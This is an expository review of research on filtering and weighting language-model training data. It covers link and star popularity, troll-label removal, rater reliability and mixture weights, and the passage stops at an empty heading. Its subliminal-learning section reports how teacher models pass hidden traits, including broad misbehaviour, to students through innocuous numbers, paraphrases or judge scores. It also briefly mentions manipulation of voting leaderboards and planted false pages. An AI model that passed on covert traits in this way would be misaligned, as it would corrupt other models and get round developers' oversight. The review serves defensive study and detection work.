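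Badoni and colleagues do not report repeated runs, which would have taken a lot of computing time, since each model of this size took about 90 hours on four high-end graphics processors. The six mixtures they tried, using two measures of centrality and three proportions, give some idea of the noise, with scores ranging from 39.5 to 41.4. The headline figure is the best of the six. Five of them beat the uniform sample, and the average gain was 0.9 points, so a small benefit from balancing is plausible.

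With 412 million parameters, however, the model trained on the half-and-half mixture scored 31.5, a full point below uniform sampling, and the best of the six mixtures beat uniform sampling by only 0.1. Badoni and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from both kinds of host. They may be right, but Li and colleagues found that training datasets rank in much the same order when tested with models of this size as with 7-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.84 between the scores.

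The gain at the larger size is also concentrated in three of the 23 tests, which supply more than half of it. The average gain on the other 20 is 0.8 points. One of the three is CommonsenseQA, where each question has five possible answers, so guessing scores 20%. As the share of central hosts rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, accuracy on this test went from 20.1% to 31.8% to 34.2%. Such a large jump between similar mixtures probably means that these models are close to guessing and sometimes score well by chance. Another of the three, a set of law-school admission puzzles, has only 230 questions. The half-and-half mixture gained 5.7 points on it, but the standard error of a difference between two models on so few questions is about 4 points.

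The further 1.5-point gain from combining centrality with the classifier is even harder to interpret. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from CommonsenseQA and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The model trained with the classifier alone scored 50.8% on BoolQ, well below the 58.0% for uniform sampling. All 18 combinations that the team tried beat the classifier alone, but they were all compared with the same single run, so all 18 would look good if that run scored low by chance.

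The formula for combining the scores raises another doubt. Before multiplying a host's centrality by a page's classifier score, the team converts each score s as follows:

converted score = e^(s − highest s)

Facebook's betweenness is about 0.198, and most hosts have values below 0.00001. If the team applied the formula as printed, nearly every host would get the same converted score, e^(−0.198), or about 0.82. Converted classifier scores can range from 0.37 to 1, so multiplying the two would rank pages almost exactly as the classifier does, apart from pages on a few giant platforms. The smaller model's results fit this reading, since choosing the pages with the highest product averaged 34.5, the same as the classifier alone. The extra 1.5 points are therefore weak evidence that centrality adds to a content filter.

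### Why links predict quality so poorly

Ostendorff measured how many good pages a crawler would find if it visited the hosts with the highest harmonic centrality first. He simulated this on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched and stopped each crawl after 10% of them. Depending on the classifier that defined a good page, the crawler found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many good pages in this order as in a random order. A crawler given each host's true share of good pages would have found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many.

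The crawl that visited central hosts first also covered fewer top-level domains (the last part of a web address, such as .org or .uk), with 223 compared with 422 for a random order. Many top-level domains belong to countries, so favoring central hosts may leave out some countries' websites altogether.

Language is part of Ostendorff's explanation. Li and colleagues' classifier favors non-English hosts over English ones, and centrality also varies with language. The rank correlation between harmonic centrality and the classifier's scores was slightly positive among English hosts (+0.064) and among non-English hosts (+0.017), but negative across all hosts combined (−0.083).

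Language can also make popularity look more useful than it is. The Nemotron quality classifier gives English higher scores. Its scores had a correlation of +0.167 with centrality across all hosts, but +0.127 among English hosts and only +0.012 among the others. Comparing only English hosts removes this distortion, and the relationship is still weak. The highest correlation there for any of the ten main classifiers was +0.237, so centrality accounted for about 6% of the variation in how hosts ranked.

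Ostendorff also suggests that pooling different top-level domains hides a positive relationship between PageRank and quality. His breakdown of harmonic centrality by broad domain type gives this only limited support. The correlation between harmonic centrality and the quality scores from Li and colleagues' classifier was +0.050 for government websites, −0.028 for commercial ones and −0.098 for academic ones.

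Neither explanation fully accounts for the training results. Li et al. and Yu et al. both trained on English pages, so differences between languages cannot explain why popular pages produced worse models. A better explanation for their results is that popular hosts contain very mixed material. About half of the variation in page scores is between pages on the same host, and the best-connected hosts include social networks and video platforms with millions of writers. People also link to such sites because they are useful, whether or not they contain much good prose.

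Common Crawl's own choices also have little connection to page quality. Across 5.65 million hosts in its early 2024 release, the correlation between how much of a host had been fetched and the share of good pages among the fetched pages was −0.08. The median share of good pages was 20% on the least-crawled hosts and 4% on those crawled almost completely. Ostendorff does not consider this a fault, because Common Crawl aims to provide a broad sample of the web for many purposes. Centrality may also help a crawler discover new websites, which a simulation on pages already fetched cannot test.

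### Stars on GitHub

Developers of code models could measure a project's popularity by its stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Several early collections of code, including the one in the Pile, used stars as a sign of quality.

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested filtering by popularity on Python, Java and JavaScript code. They trained one model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of their cleaned code and another only on files from projects with at least 5 stars, using 118 billion tokens for each. In the main test, the models wrote short programs from descriptions. The star filter lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three languages. It also lowered accuracy at restoring a missing line of code, from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61%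 to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the filter reduced the code from 268 to 83 gigabytes. With the same amount of training, the model saw each remaining file about three times as often. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that the smaller dataset cannot fully explain the result, because the filtered model fell behind early in training, when repetition should matter least. This is reasonable evidence, but they did not train a model on a random 83 gigabytes of the code, which would have separated the effect of selecting by stars from that of having less data.

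Filters based on the code itself did better. Stricter removal of near-duplicates raised the share of solved problems by 1 to 4 percentage points. Keeping files with a reasonable proportion of comments had smaller and less consistent benefits. Each of these filters removed only about a fifth of the code, so they also risked less. The team used both for the final SantaCoder model and left out the star filter.

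### When no filter works best

All of these experiments limited how much training the models received, so a filter mainly determined which pages were used for it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the case where computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They trained models of different sizes on a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, repeating the text for as long as this helped, and did the same with five filtered versions of that pool. The filters kept English pages, removed repetitive ones, required common English words, applied a full set of cleaning rules, or added a quality classifier and the removal of duplicates to those rules.

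The team measured how well each model predicted text from three other collections, two of them made up of educational or machine-written text. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results and showed no sign of catching up with most of the filtered versions. With 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions, even though the test collections were in English and the English filter had kept only 28% of the pool. The larger models apparently learned something useful from text that a developer would normally discard.

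The strictest filter left about 2% of the pool, or 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Training a large model soon runs through that much text, and this shortage is central to the result. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had far more text than they could train their models on. Their 7-billion-parameter models scored 41.0 when the classifier kept the top 10% of pages, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%, so stricter filtering gave better results.

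It is uncertain when a real corpus is better left unfiltered. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger pools, using the full set of cleaning rules as the only filter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Extending the trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would give better results at about 10^30 computing operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. The pools they tested were at least 24,000 times smaller than that one.

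The team also deliberately added junk to the pool. Random strings of letters did little harm to the larger models, and pages with their words in shuffled order even helped a model with 330 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can learn to treat junk separately from ordinary text. But nothing in the form of a false statement sets it apart from the rest of an otherwise normal page. The researchers expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital.

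They argue that Common Crawl contains few such errors. In a small check, they searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones per question. But exam questions concern settled facts, so this check provides little evidence about disputed political claims or deliberate propaganda.

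These results mean that the best threshold for a content filter depends on how much computing power and text a developer has. A good classifier helps a model learn more from limited training, but with enough training, the text the classifier removes may help the model more than the improvement in average quality does. Mohri and colleagues did not test a popularity filter, but any filter that discards usable text has the same drawback. Filters based on links or stars also failed to help when training was limited, which is when filtering should help most.

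A blocklist of websites that publish false or planted text is meant to keep a model from learning false claims. A model's accuracy in predicting ordinary educational text does not show whether it has learned such claims. A developer may therefore have reason to remove those websites even when an unfiltered corpus gives the best average performance.

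## Experiments in which the author of every example is known

Web text rarely has a reliable author label, so most source filters assess the website that hosts it. Researchers need data in which every example has a known author to test whether a writer's record provides information that the text itself doesn't. Several teams have built such data from messages to chatbots and from Reddit posts. More recently, others have used language models as the authors, since an experimenter can control exactly what information a model receives before it writes.

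### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied a chatbot that learns from the public. Users send messages and label them as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Honest users, called helpers, label correctly, and trolls do not. The team simulated the users by taking 30,000 messages that paid workers had already written and labelled, assigning about ten to each imaginary user, and corrupting the trolls' labels. Each training set had 200 messages from about 20 users, and half of the messages came from trolls.

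A standard troll flips 80% of the labels, which makes 40% of the whole training set wrong. A classifier trained on all of it had an error rate of 31% on clean test messages, compared with 4% when every user was honest. The best method against these trolls works as follows:

1. Divide the training messages into several groups.
2. For each group, train a model on all the other groups and have it label the messages in the group it has not seen.
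3. Mark an example as suspect if the model's label differs from the user's.
4. Work out the share of suspect examples for each user, and drop every user whose share exceeds a threshold.
5. Drop the remaining users' suspect examples too.
6. Train a model on what is left, use it to clean the separate set of messages that decides when training stops, and then train the final classifier.

Skipping step 4 gives a content filter, which judges each example alone. Skipping step 5 gives a source filter that only removes whole users. A softer method, PURR, scores each example x by mixing the two kinds of evidence:

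score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × (average of f over the same user's other examples)

Here f is the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label, and the method drops examples with low scores. With α = 1, the formula ignores the user's record. (The paper's text says α = 0, which does not match its formula.)

The next table gives the results for standard trolls. Precision is the share of removed examples that were trolling, and recall is the share of trolling examples that the method removed. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall for a training set of 120 correct and 80 flipped labels.

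| What the method removes | Error | Precision | Recall | Correct labels left | Flipped labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | – | – | 120 | 80 |
| Suspect examples | 19% | 57% | 68% | 79 | 26 |
| Suspect users | 23% | 67% | 69% | 93 | 25 |
| Both | 12% | 54% | 83% | 63 | 14 |
| Low PURR scores | 15% | 52% | 95% | 50 | 4 |
| Exactly the flipped labels | 8% | 100% | 100% | 120 | 0 |

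The combined method discarded nearly half of the correct labels but still produced the best classifier of the four practical methods. PURR produced the cleanest data but kept only a small amount.

Ju and colleagues think that removing whole users did worse than removing single examples because it also discards the trolls' correct labels. Their precision and recall figures do not support this for standard trolls, since removing users left more correct labels and about as many flipped ones. The two methods may instead have left different kinds of flipped labels. A flipped label that survives the check on single examples is at least plausible according to the checking model, whereas removing users leaves every label from a user under the threshold, even blatantly wrong ones. The four-point gap may also be partly luck, since the results are averages over ten runs with tiny datasets.

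### Why a user's record helps, and when it hurts

Suppose that the checking model judges 80% of messages correctly and that every user sends ten. The model will disagree with about two of an honest user's labels, purely through its own mistakes. If a troll flips each label with a probability of 80%, the model will disagree with 6.8 of the ten on average:

10 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 6.8

The first product covers flipped labels that the model judges correctly, and the second covers correct labels that it gets wrong.

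A filter that judges each example alone would catch 80% of the flipped labels but also discard 20% of the correct ones. A filter that drops every user with five or more disagreements would catch about 94% of the trolls and lose only 3% of the honest users. The model's mistakes on single messages largely cancel out over ten messages, just as a host's average becomes more reliable with more pages.

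The same rule discards good examples in two situations. If a part-time troll flips four labels out of ten, dropping that user removes six correct labels along with the four wrong ones. The second situation is worse because the user is honest, but writes in a dialect or about a subject that the checking model judges no better than chance. That user has a 62% probability of reaching five disagreements and losing all ten messages, even though every label is right. Pooling corrects for the model's random mistakes but magnifies any mistake it makes consistently about one kind of writer.

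### Other kinds of troll

Ju and colleagues tried five more kinds of troll, again supplying half of the data:

| Users in the other half | No removal | Suspect examples | Suspect users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Standard trolls, who flip most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Master trolls, who do so on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Lazy trolls, who mostly label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
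| Safe trolls, who mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe trolls, who mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Gaslight trolls, who send only hard unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

The user's record made the largest difference to recall with safe and unsafe trolls. A safe troll, who marks every message safe, labels the safe ones correctly, so many of the troll's labels look normal on their own. Checking examples alone found 49% of the safe trolls' bad examples, while the combined method found 96%, but precision fell from 52% to 40%. With lazy trolls, who mislabel less, using the record did not improve on checking examples alone.

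Against gaslight trolls, every form of removal in the table made the classifier worse than removing nothing. The checking models' training data contained no correctly labeled messages of this kind, so checking single examples found only 12% of these messages. Removing users found 63% with a precision of 100%, but it also had the highest error rate in the table, 38%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

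This failure matters for web text because crawled pages carry no labels. Training on them in effect treats every page as acceptable, so someone who plants misleading pages is in the position of a gaslight troll. A filter that learns what is normal from the same contaminated data is unlikely to detect those pages.

An independently trained classifier can help with this problem. Ju and colleagues took 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the American public, and had three paid workers judge each message. They then scored the messages with an existing safety classifier trained on clean data. At several weightings, combining a message's score with the average score of the same user's other messages identified poor messages better than the message's score alone. The sample is small, but the result supports using a user's average content-filter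 score as a measure of reputation, provided that the trolls did not influence the filter's training.

### From the benchmark to a working chatbot

In *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta announced that it would filter the chatbot's future training data by user. The follow-up paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), describes 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that users gave to the chatbot's messages. The team trained a model on most of these reactions to predict whether a message was good, and tested it on messages that three paid workers agreed were good or bad.

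| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All user reactions | 80.7% |
| User reactions after dropping suspect users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from paid workers | 88.8% |
| Paid labels and filtered user reactions | 89.2% |

Removing suspect users improved results by 1.3 points, far less than in the benchmark. Replacing the unfiltered reactions with a quarter as many labels from paid workers improved results by 8.1 points, though the test favors those labels because paid workers also supplied its answers. In this case, choosing a better group of labellers helped much more than removing the worst members of a large one.

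The small gain makes sense if few of the reactions were dishonest. A classifier flagged about 30% of participants for sending toxic messages or trying to provoke the chatbot, but their reactions were still informative. In these participants' conversations, paid workers approved of 77% of the chatbot's messages that had no reaction, but only 36% of those that the user had marked as off topic. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 85% and 39%. A filter that dropped people for abusive messages would therefore have discarded many honest complaints.

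### Dropping authors from Reddit

An earlier Meta experiment compared filtering by author with filtering by content, using text from real authors. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, trained chatbots with 400 million parameters on Reddit discussions. The author rule removed everything written by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged by a safety classifier. The content rule removed a training example if the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation leading up to it. The team gave each chatbot Reddit conversations to continue and counted how many of its replies a safety classifier flagged.

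| | No filter | Author rule | Utterance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data kept | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Replies flagged | 15.9% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| Replies flagged after further training on politer conversations | – | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The author rule removed more than twice as much data and left a ruder chatbot, largely because of its threshold. It keeps unsafe posts by any author as long as they make up no more than 12% of that author's posts, and Xu and colleagues conclude that many people who are usually polite are sometimes toxic. The rule also removes everything by an author with eight or fewer posts if even one is flagged. In another test, a safety classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies on Reddit, so the 12% limit was probably below the average.

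The test somewhat favors the utterance rule, because a safety classifier both selected that rule's data and helped judge the result. The advantage also disappeared after further training on conversations written by paid workers. Neither rule harmed the chatbots' ability to predict ordinary conversation, even though one removed 70% of the data. The team did not try both rules together, which worked best in the experiment with trolls.

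The two experiments differ in how bad behaviour is spread among people. In the troll experiment, a few accounts flip most of their labels, so checking each account's record finds most of the flipped labels. On Reddit, unsafe posts come from many people who mostly write harmless ones, so no threshold on authors can separate unsafe posts from harmless ones well.

### Scoring the people who rate chatbots

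Developers still collect judgements from users, and newer methods try to estimate how reliable each user is. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing people two answers from different models, one known to be better. An attentive user will choose the better model more often than a careless one:

probability of choosing the better model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often attentive people prefer the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The method estimates η from each user's history and keeps only the choices of attentive users. It doesn't need the text of the questions or answers, so it filters purely by source.

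The method needs a long history of each user's choices. If attentive users choose the better model 70% of the time (μ = 0.7), an attentive user has a 65% chance of choosing it at least seven times out of ten, and someone clicking at random has a 17% chance. With 100 choices and a threshold of 60, the chances are about 99% and 3%. A developer therefore can't tell much about newcomers, and has to either trust them or ignore them. Cai and Li's main analysis also assumes that all attentive users prefer the better model equally often, so someone who often prefers the weaker model for a legitimate reason, such as unusual needs, would look careless.

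When accounts are judged by their history, an attacker can open many accounts so that each has little history. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes two defences for websites that rank chatbots by public vote. One detects accounts with unusual voting patterns, and the other limits how often each account can vote. The limit makes an attack more expensive because the attacker needs more accounts, but it also leaves a shorter record on each account for the first defence to check.

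Removing unreliable people can also shift the judgements in the data that remain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that people who judge inconsistently are also more permissive about harmful content. Counting only the most consistent people changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, so a filter for consistency also makes the standard stricter. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) goes further and reverses the judgements of people who persistently disagree with the rest. The paper acknowledges that this works only if most people are reliable and everyone has the same goal. Otherwise, it can reverse a minority's valid preferences.

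Ju and colleagues mention another option, which they did not test: letting trusted people police the others, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism. This would give the filter new human judgements of the text, but it would take up the editors' time.

### Language models as authors

In all of these experiments, a careful reader could in principle recognise a bad example without knowing who supplied it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a case where this seems impossible. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), one model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through text unrelated to the trait.

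In the main experiment, the researchers told the teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out everything except properly formatted lists. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this removed between 23% and 38% of the data. The researchers trained the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction about owls, on the remaining numbers. When asked about its favorite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before this training. Teachers trained to behave badly in general also passed on that behavior through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

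Lists of numbers are unusual training text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used ordinary sentences instead. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed hints of the animal. As a control, the same model paraphrased the same sentences without being told to love an animal.

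After training on 10,000 paraphrases, students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the control teacher did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 points for owls, elephants and wolves, and the owl result could be due to chance. The dolphin effect was still 18.1 points when the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. When another model rechecked the paraphrases of unrelated sentences, it rejected only about 2% of those that had passed, though no human checked whether the meanings matched.

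A filter that judges meaning would treat both teachers' paraphrases the same, yet they have different effects on a student. The paraphrases differ by a faint statistical pattern in word choice, which affects only a model with the right internal structure.

### Why teacher and student must share a starting model

An invented model with two adjustable parameters, p and q, shows how this can happen. Its liking for owls equals p, and its tendency to write a certain number equals p + q. Both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and in the student. The teacher's training raises p to 1, so the teacher likes owls and also writes the number more often. The student is then trained only to write the number as often as the teacher does. This training raises p and q equally, because both affect the number equally, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's liking for owls,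 without training on any text about them. In a different model, the number might depend only on parameters that don't affect the liking for owls, and the liking would not pass on.

The theoretical result generalises this. Suppose that training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point. Its outputs on any given input then change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to match those outputs, its parameters change by

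student's step = ε × JᵀJΔ

where ε is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · (student's step) = ε × |JΔ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different parameters, its own J would replace one of the two Js in the formula, and the result could have either sign. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a small step near the shared starting point. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the later ones are not guaranteed to keep the same direction.

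Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for this shared direction inside real models. A steering vector is a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector. When the team removed the vector from a teacher that still had the instruction, students trained on the teacher's numbers picked up almost none of the trait. Students did pick up the trait from the numbers of a model that had the vector but not the instruction. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, the vector did not change the model's preferences, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

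The vectors also help explain why traits rarely pass between different models. Adding a model's own vector made that model better at predicting the numbers it had written under the instruction. But adding Olmo 3's vector for the same trait made Olmo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, a model from Alibaba. The two models evidently represent the same preference differently.

### How far the effect reaches into web text

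Several of these conditions are absent when a developer trains a new model on a web crawl. The new model starts from random parameters that it shares with no model whose text is on the web. Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment in which traits passed between different models through ordinary answers to questions, but those answers still contained hints of the traits after filtering.

The result also depends on how the student is trained. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the add-on's size, or rank. A Qwen model originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared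 when they trained all of the model's parameters. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA. It is still unclear whether the effect depends on LoRA, because the strongest and most consistent results came through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

The trait also depended on context. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with Qwen's standard opening instruction but tested it without that instruction, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when both training and testing omitted the special markers that separate chat turns. Raw web pages have neither a standard opening instruction nor such markers.

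Mixing in data from other sources weakens the effect further. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced part of a 10,000-example dataset with numbers from an unbiased source. The student's preference grew with the share of examples from the biased teacher. Published demonstrations typically need tens of thousands of examples, as Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. In their experiments, the extra examples helped mainly by averaging out random noise that training amplifies, and less by revealing the trait. A few texts from a biased model scattered through trillions of words are therefore unlikely to have much effect, though none of these experiments trained a model on a mixed web corpus.

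The risk is greater when developers train a model on text from a copy of it or a closely related model, as they do when a model helps to write its own training data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed traits through a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge model with a hidden trait score a student's own attempts at an unrelated task, and the trait could pass to the student through the scores alone.

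Some new detection methods analyze the text together with the model that will be trained on it. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* searches for an instruction that would explain the data, and identified the teacher's animal whenever the dataset was strong enough to change the student. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the parameter updates computed from a teacher's text correlate with the teacher's steering vector. Both methods are content filters in that they need no record of the author, but they are far more elaborate than a classifier that scores single pages.

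Knowing the source would be simpler, and Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the teacher directly may still work. A useful record would have to include the model's instructions and any extra training it had received before it wrote the text, as well as its name. Their dolphin-loving teacher and control teacher were both GPT-4.1 nano and differed only in their instructions. A developer can keep such a record for text from its own models, but someone who crawls the same text from a website can't recover it.

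## Training runs that weight or label sources instead of removing them

Most of the filters described so far either keep a text or drop it. A developer who knows where a text came from can instead keep it and change how often the model trains on that source, or put the source's name in front of the text during training. Both methods keep more of the corpus than filtering does, and several teams have tested them in controlled training runs.

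### What a mixture weight does

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of ways to choose mixture weights, write a corpus as a weighted sum of its parts:

P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of text in part i, and kᵢ is its mixture weight, the probability that the next training text comes from that part. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. A source filter is the special case in which some weights are 0.

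A part's weight and size together determine how many times the model reads it:

times read = weight × total training tokens / tokens in the part

Suppose that an invented corpus contains 900 billion tokens of web pages, 90 billion of books and 10 billion of encyclopedia articles, and that a developer trains a model on 1 trillion tokens. The model then reads each part this many times:

| Weights (web, books, encyclopedia) | Web pages | Books | Encyclopedia |
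|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size (90%, 9%, 1%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| More encyclopedia (86%, 9%, 5%) | 0.96 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Temperature of 2 (70%, 22%, 7%) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Equal (33%, 33%, 33%) | 0.37 | 3.7 | 33.3 |

Moving four percentage points from the web to the encyclopedia barely changes how much of the web the model trains on, but the model then trains on every encyclopedia article five times. The third row uses a common compromise between proportional and equal weights. It raises each part's share of the corpus to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

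Repeating a small source too many times in training can make a model memorise it instead of learning from it, so some methods limit the repeats. OLMo-core, the code that trains the Olmo models, lets a developer set a target share and a maximum number of repeats for each source, according to its *Data Mixing* documentation.

### Removing one part of the Pile at a time

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) divided the Pile into nine parts to find out how much each source contributes. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole collection and nine more models that each left out a different part. They then trained each model further on answering questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table shows how the average score of each of the nine models differed from that of the model trained on the whole Pile.

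| Part removed | Share of the Pile | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (pages chosen by Reddit votes) | 7% | −1.4% |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2% |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2% |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4% |

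Removing Common Crawl, the least selective source, hurt performance the most, but the books mattered more for their size. Removing them lowered performance by about 0.4% for each percentage point of the corpus they made up, compared with 0.2% for Common Crawl. Removing the code made almost no difference, but none of the questions required programming, so this result is weak evidence about the value of code in general.

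Removing a source did not necessarily stop a model from learning its subject. Removing the academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books already cover much of the same material. PubMed was an exception, and removing it lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, more than removing any other part of the training data did. Blocking a source may therefore keep a subject out of a model only if few other sources cover it.

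The results for single subjects are noisy. Removing the social media text, about 1% of the corpus, changed some of them by more than 3% in either direction. All nine reduced models did worse than the full model on questions about web text, including the one trained on almost the whole corpus. The full model may have scored well on those questions by chance, which would make every removal look more harmful than it was.

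Longpre and colleagues also tested content filters, this time on C4, a cleaned copy of a 2019 Common Crawl release. One was the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM model, which gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the text raised the average score on the benchmarks by 2.5%. Stricter thresholds raised it less, and the strictest, which removed 54% of the text, raised it by 0.7%.

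Three of their experiments removed 27% of a corpus, which allows a rough comparison:

| What the team removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Lowest-quality 27% of C4, according to the classifier | +1.2% |
| Highest-quality 27% of C4, according to the classifier | −3.1% |
| Common Crawl, from the Pile | −4.8% |

Removing a whole source had the largest effect of the three, and that effect was harmful. The comparison is loose because the two corpora differ. Removing Common Crawl also makes the Pile less varied, whereas C4 is still a broad sample of the web after either cut.

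The other content filter removed text that a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit labelled toxic, meaning profane, insulting or threatening. Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising it, and their scores on ordinary questions fell by 2.7% at the strictest threshold. The quality filter made models more likely to write toxic text, partly because its classifier gave high scores to books, which contained more profanity and sexual content than any other part of the Pile. Removing the books reduced toxic output by about 6%.

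### Finding good weights with small models

Removing a source compares only two weights, the usual one and 0. The best weight may be somewhere between them or higher than both, and with many sources there are far too many combinations to try. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, use very small models to narrow down the search:

1. Draw several hundred random mixtures and train a tiny model on each.
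2. Fit a formula that predicts a model's error from its mixture weights.
3. Use the formula to predict the error for many more mixtures, and average the 100 best.
4. Train the large model on that average.

In the main experiment, the team trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens from 17 parts of the Pile. They measured error by how badly each model predicted web text held back from training. Training all 512 models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters.

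The simplest formula for the second step is a linear regression:

predicted error = w₀ + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + w₁₇k₁₇

This formula always recommends giving 100% of the weight to the source with the lowest w. It can't represent a source that helps only up to a point, or two sources that work well together. The team therefore also tried a collection of decision trees, which can represent both. They tested both methods on 64 new mixtures by training a 1-billion-parameter model on each mixture. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.88 for the linear formula and 0.97 for the trees, so results from the tiny models predicted the order of models a thousand times larger very well.

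The choice of mixture can matter a great deal. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, ranged from 18.9% to 33.5% across the 64 mixtures. On a test of social common sense, scores varied by only 1.5 points. But the random mixtures included extreme ones that no developer would choose, so the LAMBADA range overstates how much the choice matters in practice. In further tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters, RegMix's weights did better than weights chosen by people.

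General web text had the strongest positive correlation with test results, ahead of more reputable sources such as Wikipedia. This agrees with the removal experiments and is evidence against the old habit of giving sources extra weight only because they seem respectable.

In later work, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues predicted results significantly better by giving the regression more information than the weights alone (*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*). Chen and colleagues warn that learned weights often transfer poorly to a different model or corpus.

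RegMix also minimises only the error that a developer chooses to measure. Liu and colleagues measured how well models predict web text, so a fluent propaganda site could get a high weight. To reduce the influence of unreliable sources, a developer would need a different target, such as accuracy on questions that those sources get wrong.

### Whether sources are the right groups to weight

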